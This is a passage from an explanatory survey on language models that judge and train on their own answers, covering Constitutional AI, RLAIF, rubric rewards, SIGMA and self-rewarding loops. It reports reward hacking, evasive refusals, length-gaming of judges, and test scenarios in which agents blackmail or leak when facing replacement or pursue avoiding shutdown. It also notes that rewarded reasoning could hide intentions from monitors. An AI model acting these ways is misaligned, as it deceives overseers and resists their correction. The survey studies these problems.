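Lambert notes that reasoning models may generate 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, which makes sampling answers the bottleneck in training.

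### Revising after a critique

Revision uses a verdict to produce a new answer instead of choosing among the samples. The model rewrites its answer using a critique, which it may have written itself. This takes three calls to a model instead of one, and the model doesn't change unless developers also train it on the revised answers.

Several early studies reported large gains from having models revise their own answers. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They asked each model to answer, review its answer for problems, and answer again. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

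| Model | Test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

Some of the earlier studies had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the model could only change wrong answers. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 84.3% on GSM8K. Without it, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The wording of the request affected the results (with one alternative, Llama 2 fell only to 58% after the first revision), but none of the wordings tested raised accuracy. A majority vote worked better with the same number of calls. For another version of GPT-3.5, a vote among three answers raised accuracy on GSM8K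 from 76.7% to 82.5%.

Revision gets riskier as the first answers get better. A model that starts at 95.5% accuracy and corrects half its wrong answers gains about 2.3 points. It loses all of that gain if it also makes 2.4% of its right answers wrong, so a critic for a strong model must raise very few false alarms.

The models in that study had no special training as critics. Since then, researchers have trained critics on what happens after the critique, as with the 2025 critic for programs that earned rewards for better revisions. But rewarding the final result can give a critique undeserved credit, since a capable model may improve its answer while ignoring the advice. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, designed a reward to deal with this. Their method has two alternating stages:

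1. The critic writes four critiques of the same answer, and the answering model revises the answer once for each. A judge sees the question, the original, the critique and the revision. It considers whether the flaw was real, whether the revision followed the advice, whether that aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the request. It then gives a score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's reward under GRPO.
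2. The updated critic helps the answering model revise more answers. A judge that does not see the critiques compares each revision with its original. Revisions that win become the preferred answers in DPO pairs, so the model learns to write the better version without needing a critique.

The critic and the answering model both began as Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On a writing test, the answering model scored 72.33 before training and 76.72 after three rounds. It scored 75.96 when the critic was trained only once, 75.63 when the critic's reward depended only on how much the answer improved, and 75.41 with an untrained critic of 120 billion parameters. Most of the gain therefore came from training on revised answers at all, and the new reward and repeated rounds added about a point. The evidence for repeated rounds was stronger when three students compared answers to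 50 of the prompts. A majority of the students preferred the model from the full method on 36 prompts and the one trained with a fixed critic on 5.

The best evidence that the critiques themselves were useful comes from a test run before the answering model had any training. Revising an answer raised its score by 2.78 points when the model had a critique of that answer, 0.97 points with no critique, and 0.55 points with a critique of a different answer. Even irrelevant critiques did not lead to lower scores on average, unlike the reviews in the 2023 tests. This may be because a needless edit doesn't necessarily make a piece of writing worse, but a needless change to a correct number makes it wrong.

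These results do not overturn the 2023 finding, because Kim and colleagues studied writing and research reports, not problems with one right answer. Their judge was also the 120-billion-parameter model, so some of the improvement may reflect its knowledge. The results do show that a critique has to suit the model that receives it. Larger critics wrote critiques that a judge rated more highly, but on average these critiques hardly improved the revisions.

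### What training can add

A model that learns only from its own verdicts receives no new information about the world, but it can still improve. Huang, Block and colleagues explain this improvement as sharpening, which shifts the model's probability towards the answers it rates most highly. The model may already rate good answers above bad ones but seldom write the good ones, and training makes them its usual answers.

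Suppose a model starts its answer with "Six" 40% of the time and always continues in the same way. It starts with "Boil" 60% of the time, then continues in one of three equally likely ways. The answer that starts with "Six" is the most probable, at 40% against 20% for each of the others. Greedy decoding misses it because it picks "Boil", the more probable first word. Comparing these four answers is easy, but finding the most probable answer among all possible texts can be computationally intractable. Sharpening moves this search into training. Once one answer has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always finds it.

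Sharpening works only if the good answer turns up in the samples. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, for any method that learns by sampling and scoring a model's answers, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the average of 1 / (probability of the best answer). If the model gives the best answer once in a thousand tries, it will take about a thousand samples to get it. An imperfect judge also accepts wrong answers, and at that rate the example judge would accept about 375 of them for every right one. The researchers' proofs use the model's own probabilities as the score, and they did not test written verdicts.

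This account suggests that self-judging makes existing abilities more reliable but adds few new ones. The best evidence comes from training with answer keys, where wrong verdicts are much less of a problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training by pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. The trained models did better with one try, but the original models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 tries. The researchers also read the original model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved. For 24 of them, at least one answer had sound reasoning, so lucky guesses do not seem to explain the original models' lead.

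In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) reached a similar conclusion about 20 newer models that had already learned to reason at length before reinforcement learning. Under tight limits on answer length, most of the change in their scores came from how often they finished within the limit. With enough room, the trained models were right more often on problems that the original models also finished. Problems that only the trained model could solve added at most 2.1 percentage points on any test. Yang counted a problem as unsolved after only eight failed tries, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters. Neither study rules out larger effects from the much bigger training runs behind the leading models.

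Greater reliability can still make new tasks possible. If its errors are independent, a model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time will complete the task about once in a thousand tries. At 95% per step, it will succeed about 60% of the time, even though it has learned no new steps.

Some trained models do exceed the original model's limits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models, both when they get one try at a problem and when they get 256. The method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. These gains are compatible with the sharpening account because the teacher supplies outside information. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) proposes rewarding a model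 for trying different kinds of answer, so that training isn't limited to the answers it already favours. Huang, Block and colleagues found that, in theory, deliberate exploration can work even if the model rarely gives the best answer at the start, but only under restrictive assumptions about the model.

*Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) used reinforcement learning to compare two ways of training three small models. One was sharpening, which concentrates probability on answers the model was already likely to give, and the other was rewarding the model for the task itself. On mathematics, sharpening gave limited gains and was unstable, while task rewards gave larger gains and more stable training. Training with an answer key therefore seems to do more than sharpen the model. How much of that advantage a judge's verdicts can provide depends on how accurate they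 are on the model's own answers.

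## Judging by written principles and rubrics

When a question has no answer key and no expert to grade the answers, a model can judge them against written standards. These may be broad principles for every question, such as avoiding harm, or a rubric for a single question. People then write far less than they would if they graded the answers themselves, but the verdicts depend heavily on how the model interprets the text.

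### Constitutional AI

Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced human judgements about harm with those of a model that applied a short list of written principles, called the constitution. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned from people's choices to be helpful and harmless, but it often answered sensitive questions with replies like "I can't answer that" because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had rewarded evasion.

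They started with a model that had learned from human comparisons to be helpful but not harmless. The first stage teaches by critique and revision:

1. The model answers a request designed to provoke a harmful reply. In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random and instructs the model to criticise its answer accordingly. The model objects that the break-in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
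3. The model rewrites the answer, and now advises against the idea.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until there are four revisions.

Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pre-trained model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful answers to preserve its helpfulness.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. A judge, usually a pretrained model with no further training, compares them using a written principle, such as choosing the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give. The judge's probabilities for the two answers become the label for training a reward model. If the judge gives the first answer 70% and the second 30%, the reward model learns to predict 70% for the first. The reward model learned from 182,831 of these labels about harm and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness.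 Its scores then served as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Training on the judge's probabilities gave much better results than recording each verdict as a certain win for one answer. But when the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the answering model learned to give more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these labels to between 40% and 60%, which improved training. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% label trains the reward model to score one answer 4.6 points above the other, while a 60% label trains it to score that answer only 0.4 points higher.

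People still wrote the principles, 42,496 of the harmful requests, and the worked examples of critiques and revisions, and they made all the helpfulness comparisons.

Crowdworkers also found the 52-billion-parameter model less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, at a given level of helpfulness, and it was almost never evasive. The comparison was not quite fair, because these testers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objections over an equally harmless evasive one, while the workers who produced the older labels had simply picked the more harmless answer. Part of the new model's lead may therefore come from a change of goal rather than from better judging. One reason for trying the method, though, was to be able to change the goal without collecting new labels.

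Too much training led to reward hacking. The model became overly harsh with people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help, although they judged this by reading samples and did not measure it.

### AI labels against human labels

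Because Bai and colleagues mixed human and AI labels and changed the instructions, their results don't show how the two kinds of label compare on the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, where RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained the smallest model in Google's PaLM 2 family with human labels and, separately, with labels from the largest one, keeping everything else in the training the same. For each pair of answers, the largest model wrote an explanation and then gave a probability for each answer. The researchers showed it every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

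The table shows how often people preferred the first model named in each row.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 52% |

On a third task, avoiding harm in conversation, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before either. Both kinds of training made summaries longer, but the trained models still did better than the starting model when the researchers corrected for length. Combining AI and human labels did not improve on human labels alone.

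The largest model agreed with human choices between summaries 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues say this compares well with the 73–77% agreement among people, but they tested the judge only on pairs where the human annotator was very confident, and those pairs were probably easier than average.

Even a much weaker judge was useful. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7% of the same pairs. When Lee and colleagues used it to label summaries for an answering model of the same size, people preferred the trained model to the starting model 68% of the time, close to the 71% with the large judge. A weak judge's mistakes may largely cancel out over many thousands of pairs, as long as they aren't all biased in the same direction. Although the two models were the same size, only the answering model had already learned from example summaries.

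Lee and colleagues also tried training without the reward model. The judge instead rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 20% probability to a score of 6, 50% to 7 and 30% to 8, the average is 7.1, which the program then rescales to lie between −1 and 1.

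People preferred summaries from the model trained directly on the judge's scores to the starting model's summaries 74% of the time, and to those from a model trained through a separate reward model 60% of the time. Both training methods used the same small judge. The researchers suggest that a reward model becomes outdated because it learns from the starting model's answers but then has to score different ones as training changes the model. Scoring every new answer directly avoids this but requires running the judge throughout training.

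In helpful dialogue, the judge was the same model that training started from, and people preferred the trained version 66% of the time. Because people made the final comparison, this result is some of the clearest evidence that a model can improve by learning from its own verdicts. However, it comes from one small 2023 model and everyday conversation, where a judge seldom needs knowledge that the answering model lacks.

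More detailed instructions did little to improve the judge. Instructions resembling the guidelines for human annotators raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 77.4% on summaries, but made no real difference for helpfulness (67.6% against 67.8%). Perhaps the judge had already learned roughly what makes a conversation helpful. Rubrics are more specific, giving the judge criteria for one particular question.

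### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion a weight and have a judge decide whether an answer meets it. The reward is then:

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

They use weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Avoiding a common or serious mistake, which they call a pitfall, counts 0.9. A rubric for the soft-boiled egg might be:

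- gives a time of six to seven minutes (essential, 1.0)
- specifies boiling or cold water at the start (important, 0.7)
- mentions cooling the egg afterwards (optional, 0.3)
- avoids suggesting a microwave, in which an egg can explode (pitfall, 0.9)

| Answer | Weight of criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Six to seven minutes in boiling water, then cold water | 2.9 of 2.9 | 1.00 |
| About six minutes | 1.9 of 2.9 | 0.66 |
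| Twelve minutes, then cold water | 1.2 of 2.9 | 0.41 |
| It depends on the egg | 0.9 of 2.9 | 0.31 |

The rubric contains the right cooking time for an egg, so the judge can now mark down the twelve-minute answer even if it couldn't have produced the right time itself. The risk is now that the rubric's writer makes a mistake. If the first criterion gave twelve minutes, the judge would mark down every correct answer. The evasive answer also gets almost a third of the reward just for leaving out a dangerous suggestion.

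Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, had OpenAI models write rubrics from the question and a reference answer. One question concerns a patient with a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. The reference answer uses a formula to calculate a full dose of 780 units of bicarbonate, but recommends giving only about 150 in the first four hours because rapid correction is risky. The rubric lists both the formula and the figure of 150 as essential. A judge can easily check for both, but it might reject a different dose that a doctor would defend.

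The researchers wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions and used them to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with GRPO. The model did better when the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall score from 1 to 10 than when a program added up the rubric's weights. Whole-rubric scoring raised results by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, compared with training on a 1–10 score given without a rubric. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question.

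A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others.

| Basis for the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| 1–10 score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| 1–10 score, judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
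| Rubric written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer raised the score by almost eight points. A rubric written without one did about as well, although Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than a score based on the reference. Using the reference answer to write a rubric raised the score the most. When no expert has answered the question, a rubric written without a reference answer still achieves about two-thirds of that gain.

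Writing the rubric did not require a very strong model. When models wrote rubrics without reference answers, those by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led to a score of 31.9%, compared with 32.7% for those by a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 34.2% for those by GPT-4o. A model might therefore write usable rubrics for training another model of its own size.

The HealthBench scores may overstate the benefit. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and the final test, so the model may partly have learned what this judge accepts. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond doesn't have this problem, because that benchmark's questions have fixed answers.

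Some of the criteria were also poorly written. Pitfalls should describe a mistake as avoided, so that meeting the criterion earns credit, but the one in the bicarbonate rubric describes the mistake itself, that the answer does not mention the risks of rapid correction. A judge that took this literally could reward the omission. In one test, removing all the pitfalls left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at anticipating the mistakes that matter, but poor wording may also have contributed to this result.

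Rubrics can be useful even when there is an answer key, because a key checks only the final result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise unsound steps a right-or-wrong reward would miss.

### Kimi K2's self-critique

When the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a large open model released in 2025, it had the model judge its own answers against rubrics. According to the company's announcement, K2 uses the rubrics to grade work without a checkable result, such as research reports.

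*Kimi K2*, aakashkumarnain's summary of the technical report, describes the procedure in more detail. Moonshot first trained K2 to judge by fine-tuning it on a mix of public and in-house preference data. K2 then wrote several answers to each general request and compared them in pairs against a mixture of rubrics, some written by people. K2 could choose how much weight to give each rubric. The comparisons produced a ranking of the answers, which provided the training signal.

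A critic trained only once would fall behind the model it judges, so Moonshot kept training the critic on K2's latest answers to tasks where its verdicts could be checked. If the critic has come to favour long, confident answers, it will sometimes choose a long wrong solution to a mathematics problem over a short right one, and training will correct it. This is meant to make the critic rely less on length when it compares reports, too.

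This can only correct faults that show up on checkable tasks. A bias toward answers that open with flattery would probably remain, because solutions to mathematics problems seldom open that way. K2 did well on many benchmarks when it came out, but those scores reflect all of its training, so they don't show how much the self-critique contributed.

### SIGMA

Developers now often train models to follow a long document describing how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could use such a document to train itself without help from a stronger model. The researchers, from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, adapted Claude's constitution and an earlier research specification into eight sections on being safe, ethical and helpful. Qwen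 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, then wrote the training tasks, judged the answers and learned from the verdicts.

Each task presents a dilemma in two versions that differ in one decisive fact. For example, an AI agent might have permission for a risky action in one version but not in the other. The model writes both versions, a rubric for each, and examples of good and bad answers. It then checks its work in three ways. First, the good answer must pass the rubric, and the bad answers must fail the criteria they were written to fail. Second, the rubric and the good answer must agree with the specification. Third, the model must fail at least one criterion when it tries the task itself, so that it still has something to learn. The model revises any task that fails a check. This process produced 14,274 training questions.

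The reward multiplies two shares:

reward = share of rubric criteria met × share of specification sections followed

An answer that meets three of four criteria and follows six of the eight sections scores 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.56. An answer that meets every criterion but breaks half the sections scores 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues used the verdicts in two ways. For fine-tuning, the model wrote 16 answers to each question with the specification in view. A program kept the answer with the best rubric score among those that followed every section, and the model learned to give that answer without seeing the specification. They trained a separate version using GRPO with the combined reward.

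| Measure | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out harmful requests with tools (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| Completing harmless requests with tools | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Unethical acts by an email agent facing replacement | 79.1% | 3.8% | 9.0% |
| Pursuing goals such as avoiding shutdown | 56.6% | 19.7% | 28.9% |
| Ending on the right answer after a user objects | 84.2% | 86.3% | 85.9% |

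All the training questions were single requests in a chat, while the tests with tools and email required a series of actions. The gains are more impressive because the model can't simply have memorised the situations. However, the large drop in unethical acts comes from only three scenarios, which involved blackmail, leaks and a threat to someone's life. The score for pursuing goals such as avoiding shutdown is also hard to interpret, because the untrained model with its reasoning switched off scored 17.1%, better than either trained model, by refusing more often. More refusals probably don't explain SIGMA's gains, since both versions still refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests in a separate test.

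Training also lowered some scores. The fine-tuned version fell from 85.2% to 82.0% on GPQA-Diamond, and the version trained by reinforcement learning followed all the instructions in a request 88.4% of the time, down from 91.5%.

Both parts of the reward were necessary. Training on the specification alone raised the score for carrying out harmful requests from 22.6 to 26.7. Training on the rubrics alone lowered it to 16.1 but did little to stop the email agent's unethical acts. When the researchers used the model's first drafts of the tasks, without checks or revisions, the rate of unethical acts after reinforcement learning was 20.3% instead of 9.0%. Self-checking therefore seems to have improved the tasks, even though the same model wrote and checked them.

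The judge in SIGMA sees only the final answer, not the reasoning, so it can miss bad reasoning behind a good answer. But if the reasoning also earned rewards, the model could learn to write reasoning that the judge scores highly, and people who read it for signs of bad intentions would learn less from it. Reinforcement learning on answers alone does not directly put that pressure on the reasoning. The fine-tuned version, which scored better on several tests, does learn from written reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues leave open how that affects monitoring.

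### Choosing and interpreting the principles

The people who write the principles have considerable influence over how the model behaves. Bai and colleagues admitted that they had chosen theirs in a "fairly ad hoc" way for research, and thought a wider group should rework them. In SIGMA, when Zhang and colleagues removed the chapter on helpfulness from the principles, the model misbehaved least, but its score on harmless tool requests fell from 76.6 to 66.8. When they kept only that chapter, training did not reduce the model's compliance with harmful requests.

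Anyone can read a published list of principles and object to it, which is hardly possible with tens of thousands of private labels. But the list doesn't show how a judge will apply it. In an example from *Constitutional AI*, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store. The first revision already refuses and suggests food banks. A later critique is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, although it already does. The last critique, apparently prompted by a principle about children, is that talk of illegality may be too intense for them, though nothing in the request suggests that a child wrote it. The final revision leaves out any mention of illegality.

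Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers, and large models did about as well when they revised without writing a critique first. A vague principle may be enough to get a model to apply a standard it has already learned, even if the model can't explain it well.

Explanations seem to make principles more effective. Training reduced misbehaviour less when Zhang and colleagues cut their specification down to its headings. Adding detailed rules worked about as well as explaining the values behind the principles. Neither rules nor explanations remove the judge's influence, and the researchers warn that SIGMA strengthens the model's own reading of the specification, including any flawed or narrow values in it.

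### When a rubric falls behind

A rubric becomes less useful as the answering model improves. Once every answer gives the right cooking time for the egg, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward and no longer affects the GRPO update, which then depends only on the remaining criteria. Suppose three of four answers meet the whole egg rubric and the fourth omits only the mention of cooling. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.90, but because GRPO divides by their standard deviation, the fourth answer gets an advantage of −1.7. Training would focus on an optional detail and would not penalize new mistakes that the rubric doesn't cover.

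One remedy is to keep changing the rubric. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists EvoLM, EvoRubrics and DynamicRubric as recent methods that adapt the criteria while the answering model learns. The paper's own method, RuHarness, leaves the model unchanged and improves the software around it, such as its instructions, tools and memory, but it shows in detail how criteria can be added and removed.

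After each round of tasks, RuHarness turns common failures into new criteria. A judge that isn't shown which attempts succeeded marks each criterion as satisfied, violated or not applicable, and a program compares these marks with the results. A new criterion stays on probation until it helps distinguish failures from successes. RuHarness makes a criterion dormant when the failure it describes stops occurring, reactivates it if the failure returns, and retires it if it remains uninformative. The ten most useful criteria guide the next changes to the software.

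On tasks not used in making these changes, a Qwen agent's average success rate rose from 44.2% to 53.7%, compared with 49.2% for the best competing method. A weaker GLM agent's rate rose from 24.5% to 38.0%, compared with 32.7%. The method can detect an outdated criterion because its tasks have known results. A poem or a medical conversation may have no such result to check the criteria against, so a rubric that changes with the model could drift away from what people wanted.

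*Reward Engine* (2026) takes a more cautious approach for agents that do open-ended work. It tests a reward against counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the repaired reward still handles the earlier cases, and freezes the reward while it is in use. Like a frozen judge, the reward then avoids drift but keeps its blind spots, in its case until the next revision. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn of the opposite danger, that models and their evaluators can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines.

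## Models that reward themselves over repeated rounds

When one model both answers and judges, its verdicts may improve from round to round, or its early mistakes may grow. Yuan and colleagues hoped for improvement and measured how well the model answered and judged after each round.

### Self-rewarding on Llama 2

In their experiment, published in January 2024, they first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers people wrote for the Open Assistant project and on the 1,630 judging examples. They then ran the loop from the egg example. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each new question and scored each answer three times, and they used DPO to train it on the best and worst answers.

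The first of the paper's three iterations is the initial fine-tuning, so the model learned from its own verdicts only twice. It also had more help from other models than the name "self-rewarding" suggests. Llama 2-Chat 70B wrote the new questions in the style of eight examples, and Claude 2 compared saved versions of the model to decide when each DPO run should stop.

AlpacaEval 2, the main test, has 805 everyday requests. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each one with GPT-4 Turbo's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the model wins. MT-Bench covers several subjects separately, and GPT-4 marks the answers out of ten.

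| Measure | After initial fine-tuning | After one self-judged round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Pairs ordered as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| MT-Bench, maths, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench, other subjects | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |

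The final win rate was higher than those of Claude 2 (17.2%) and a 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.8%). The second round added almost as much as the first. Using DPO on pairs of well-scored and rejected answers was important to these gains. The model did not improve when Yuan and colleagues trained it only on the well-scored answers.

The judging results are less impressive than they look. Before any judge training, the model agreed with the human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Training on the 1,630 examples based on human rankings raised this by 13.6 points, and the two self-judged rounds added only 3.0. When the final model gave an answer full marks, people had ranked that answer highest 43.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% after the initial fine-tuning. People also wrote the answers in this test, so it doesn't measure how well the model judged its own answers.

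The judge's agreement with people also depended on its instructions. Before the model was trained to judge, it agreed with people on only 26.6% of pairs when it used a five-point scale that described each score as a separate quality level. That is worse than guessing, perhaps because the model gave many answers the same score.

The models hardly improved at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the Open Assistant examples, which contain little reasoning. The judge may also have contributed, since a wrong solution can score well on its grading scale.

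The biggest doubt is that answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and model judges tend to favour long answers. Three of the researchers at a time compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them. Their preferences followed the same trend as GPT-4's, which is reassuring, but people can favour longer answers too.

AlpacaEval later added a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the preference for longer answers. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) used it in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, when they repeated the self-rewarding procedure on Mistral-7B-Instruct. Over three self-judged rounds, the ordinary win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%, while the average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters. The length-controlled rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% after the first round, then fell to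 24.0%. Almost all of Mistral's apparent gain therefore came from longer answers. Llama 2 70B, a much larger model, may have improved more, but the 2024 win rates don't show whether it did.

### Judging the judgements

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by researchers at Meta, the University of California, Berkeley, and New York University, aims to improve the model's judging directly. Self-rewarding trains a model to answer, and any improvement in its judging is a side effect. The researchers argue that if the judging does not improve enough, the gains soon run out or the model learns to exploit the judge's errors. They therefore gave the model a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's judgements of the same answer and picks the more accurate one.

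Suppose the model twice judges an answer that says to boil an egg for twelve minutes to get a soft yolk. One judgement gives the answer 4 out of 5 for being clear and complete. The other gives it 2 because the yolk would be hard. The meta-judge should choose the second judgement, and training then makes judgements like it more likely. But the meta-judge is the same model, so if it has not learned how long a soft-boiled egg takes, it may well choose the first.

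The researchers first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the judging examples from the Llama 2 experiment. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 questions and judged every answer 11 times. The researchers then made two kinds of preference pair.

The pairs of answers included a correction for length. The preferred answer was the shortest one with a score close to the best, and the rejected answer was the longest one with a score close to the worst:

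preferred: the shortest answer scoring at least best − ρ(best − worst)

rejected: the longest answer scoring at most worst + ρ(best − worst)

If the scores run from 2 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, the preferred answer is the shortest one scoring at least 3.8, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring at most 3.2. When ρ is zero, the preferred answer is the one with the highest score and the rejected answer is the one with the lowest.

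To build the pairs of judgements, a program chose, for each question, the answer whose 11 scores varied most. The meta-judge compared the judgements of that answer two at a time, in both orders. The program used the results to give each judgement a rating, similar to a chess rating, and paired the highest-rated judgement with the lowest. It dropped pairs in which the preferred judgement was very long, because the meta-judge also favoured length. DPO used pairs of answers and pairs of judgements in the first two rounds, and only pairs of answers in the last two.

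The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The middle column is for self-rewarding with the same correction for length but no meta-judge.

| Stage | Self-rewarding | Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.92% | 22.92% |
| After fine-tuning on judging examples | 25.47% | 25.47% |
| Round 1 | 26.93% | 27.85% |
| Round 2 | 30.38% | 32.66% |
| Round 3 | 34.87% | 35.45% |
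| Round 4 | 35.49% | 39.44% |

The full method gained 16.5 points, but self-rewarding alone gained 12.6, so the meta-judge accounts for about a quarter of the improvement. The full method's lead was uneven, at 0.9, 2.3, 0.6 and 4.0 points in successive rounds. On Arena-Hard, a test with harder requests, the final scores were 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, each with a margin of error of about two points. The correction for length seems to have been at least as valuable as the meta-judge. It kept answers at about 2,000 characters throughout, and the length-controlled win rate still rose, unlike in the experiment on Mistral.

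It is unclear whether the meta-judge produced a better judge. The researchers had GPT-4 choose between two answers to each of 170 questions. The original Llama model agreed with these choices 56.0% of the time, and the final one 57.4%, a difference of two or three questions. In another test, each model picked the best and worst of seven answers, and GPT-4 checked the order. After four rounds, GPT-4 agreed with 64.5% of the picks from the model trained with the meta-judge and 64.4% from the model trained without it. Judge training had helped more in the earlier rounds. Agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the improvement did not last.

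The meta-judge had its own biases, which grew quickly. When two judgements gave different scores, it chose the one with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% after one round of training. As a result, the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 over two rounds. When two judgements gave the same score, the rate at which the meta-judge chose the first one rose from 48% to 88%.

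### Why later rounds add less

Useful pairs are harder to build when scores cluster near the maximum. As the model improves, its worst answer to a question gets closer in quality to its best, and random error in the scores increasingly determines which answer is labelled as better. Suppose each averaged score has a random error with a standard deviation of half a point. If the true scores of two answers differ by one point, the judge ranks them correctly 92% of the time. If they differ by 0.2 points, that falls to 61%, and DPO trains on many pairs in which the worse answer is labelled as better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that scores were so close to the maximum that further improvement was hard to detect, and suggests using a finer scale or comparing answers directly.

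Another remedy is to pair answers across rounds. If the rejected answer always comes from the original model and the preferred one from the latest version, the difference between them stays large. But the rejected answers may then show mistakes the current model no longer makes. A related method, SPIN, pairs a human-written answer with one the model wrote in the previous round. Yuan and colleagues point out that SPIN needs a human answer to every question and stops improving the model once its answers are as good as the human ones.

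Errors in the model's verdicts can also build up. A model that prefers long answers fills the next round's pairs with longer ones, as probably happened with Mistral-7B-Instruct.

Zhou and colleagues looked for such errors by comparing two judges inside the same model, the usual written verdict and the reward implied by DPO. That reward is higher for answers that training has made more probable. If self-rewarding works as intended, the two should mostly prefer the same answers. In Mistral-7B, they disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round. The most likely reason is that the written verdicts were close to random. They were right only about half the time on RewardBench, and random verdicts will disagree with any other judge on about half of all pairs.

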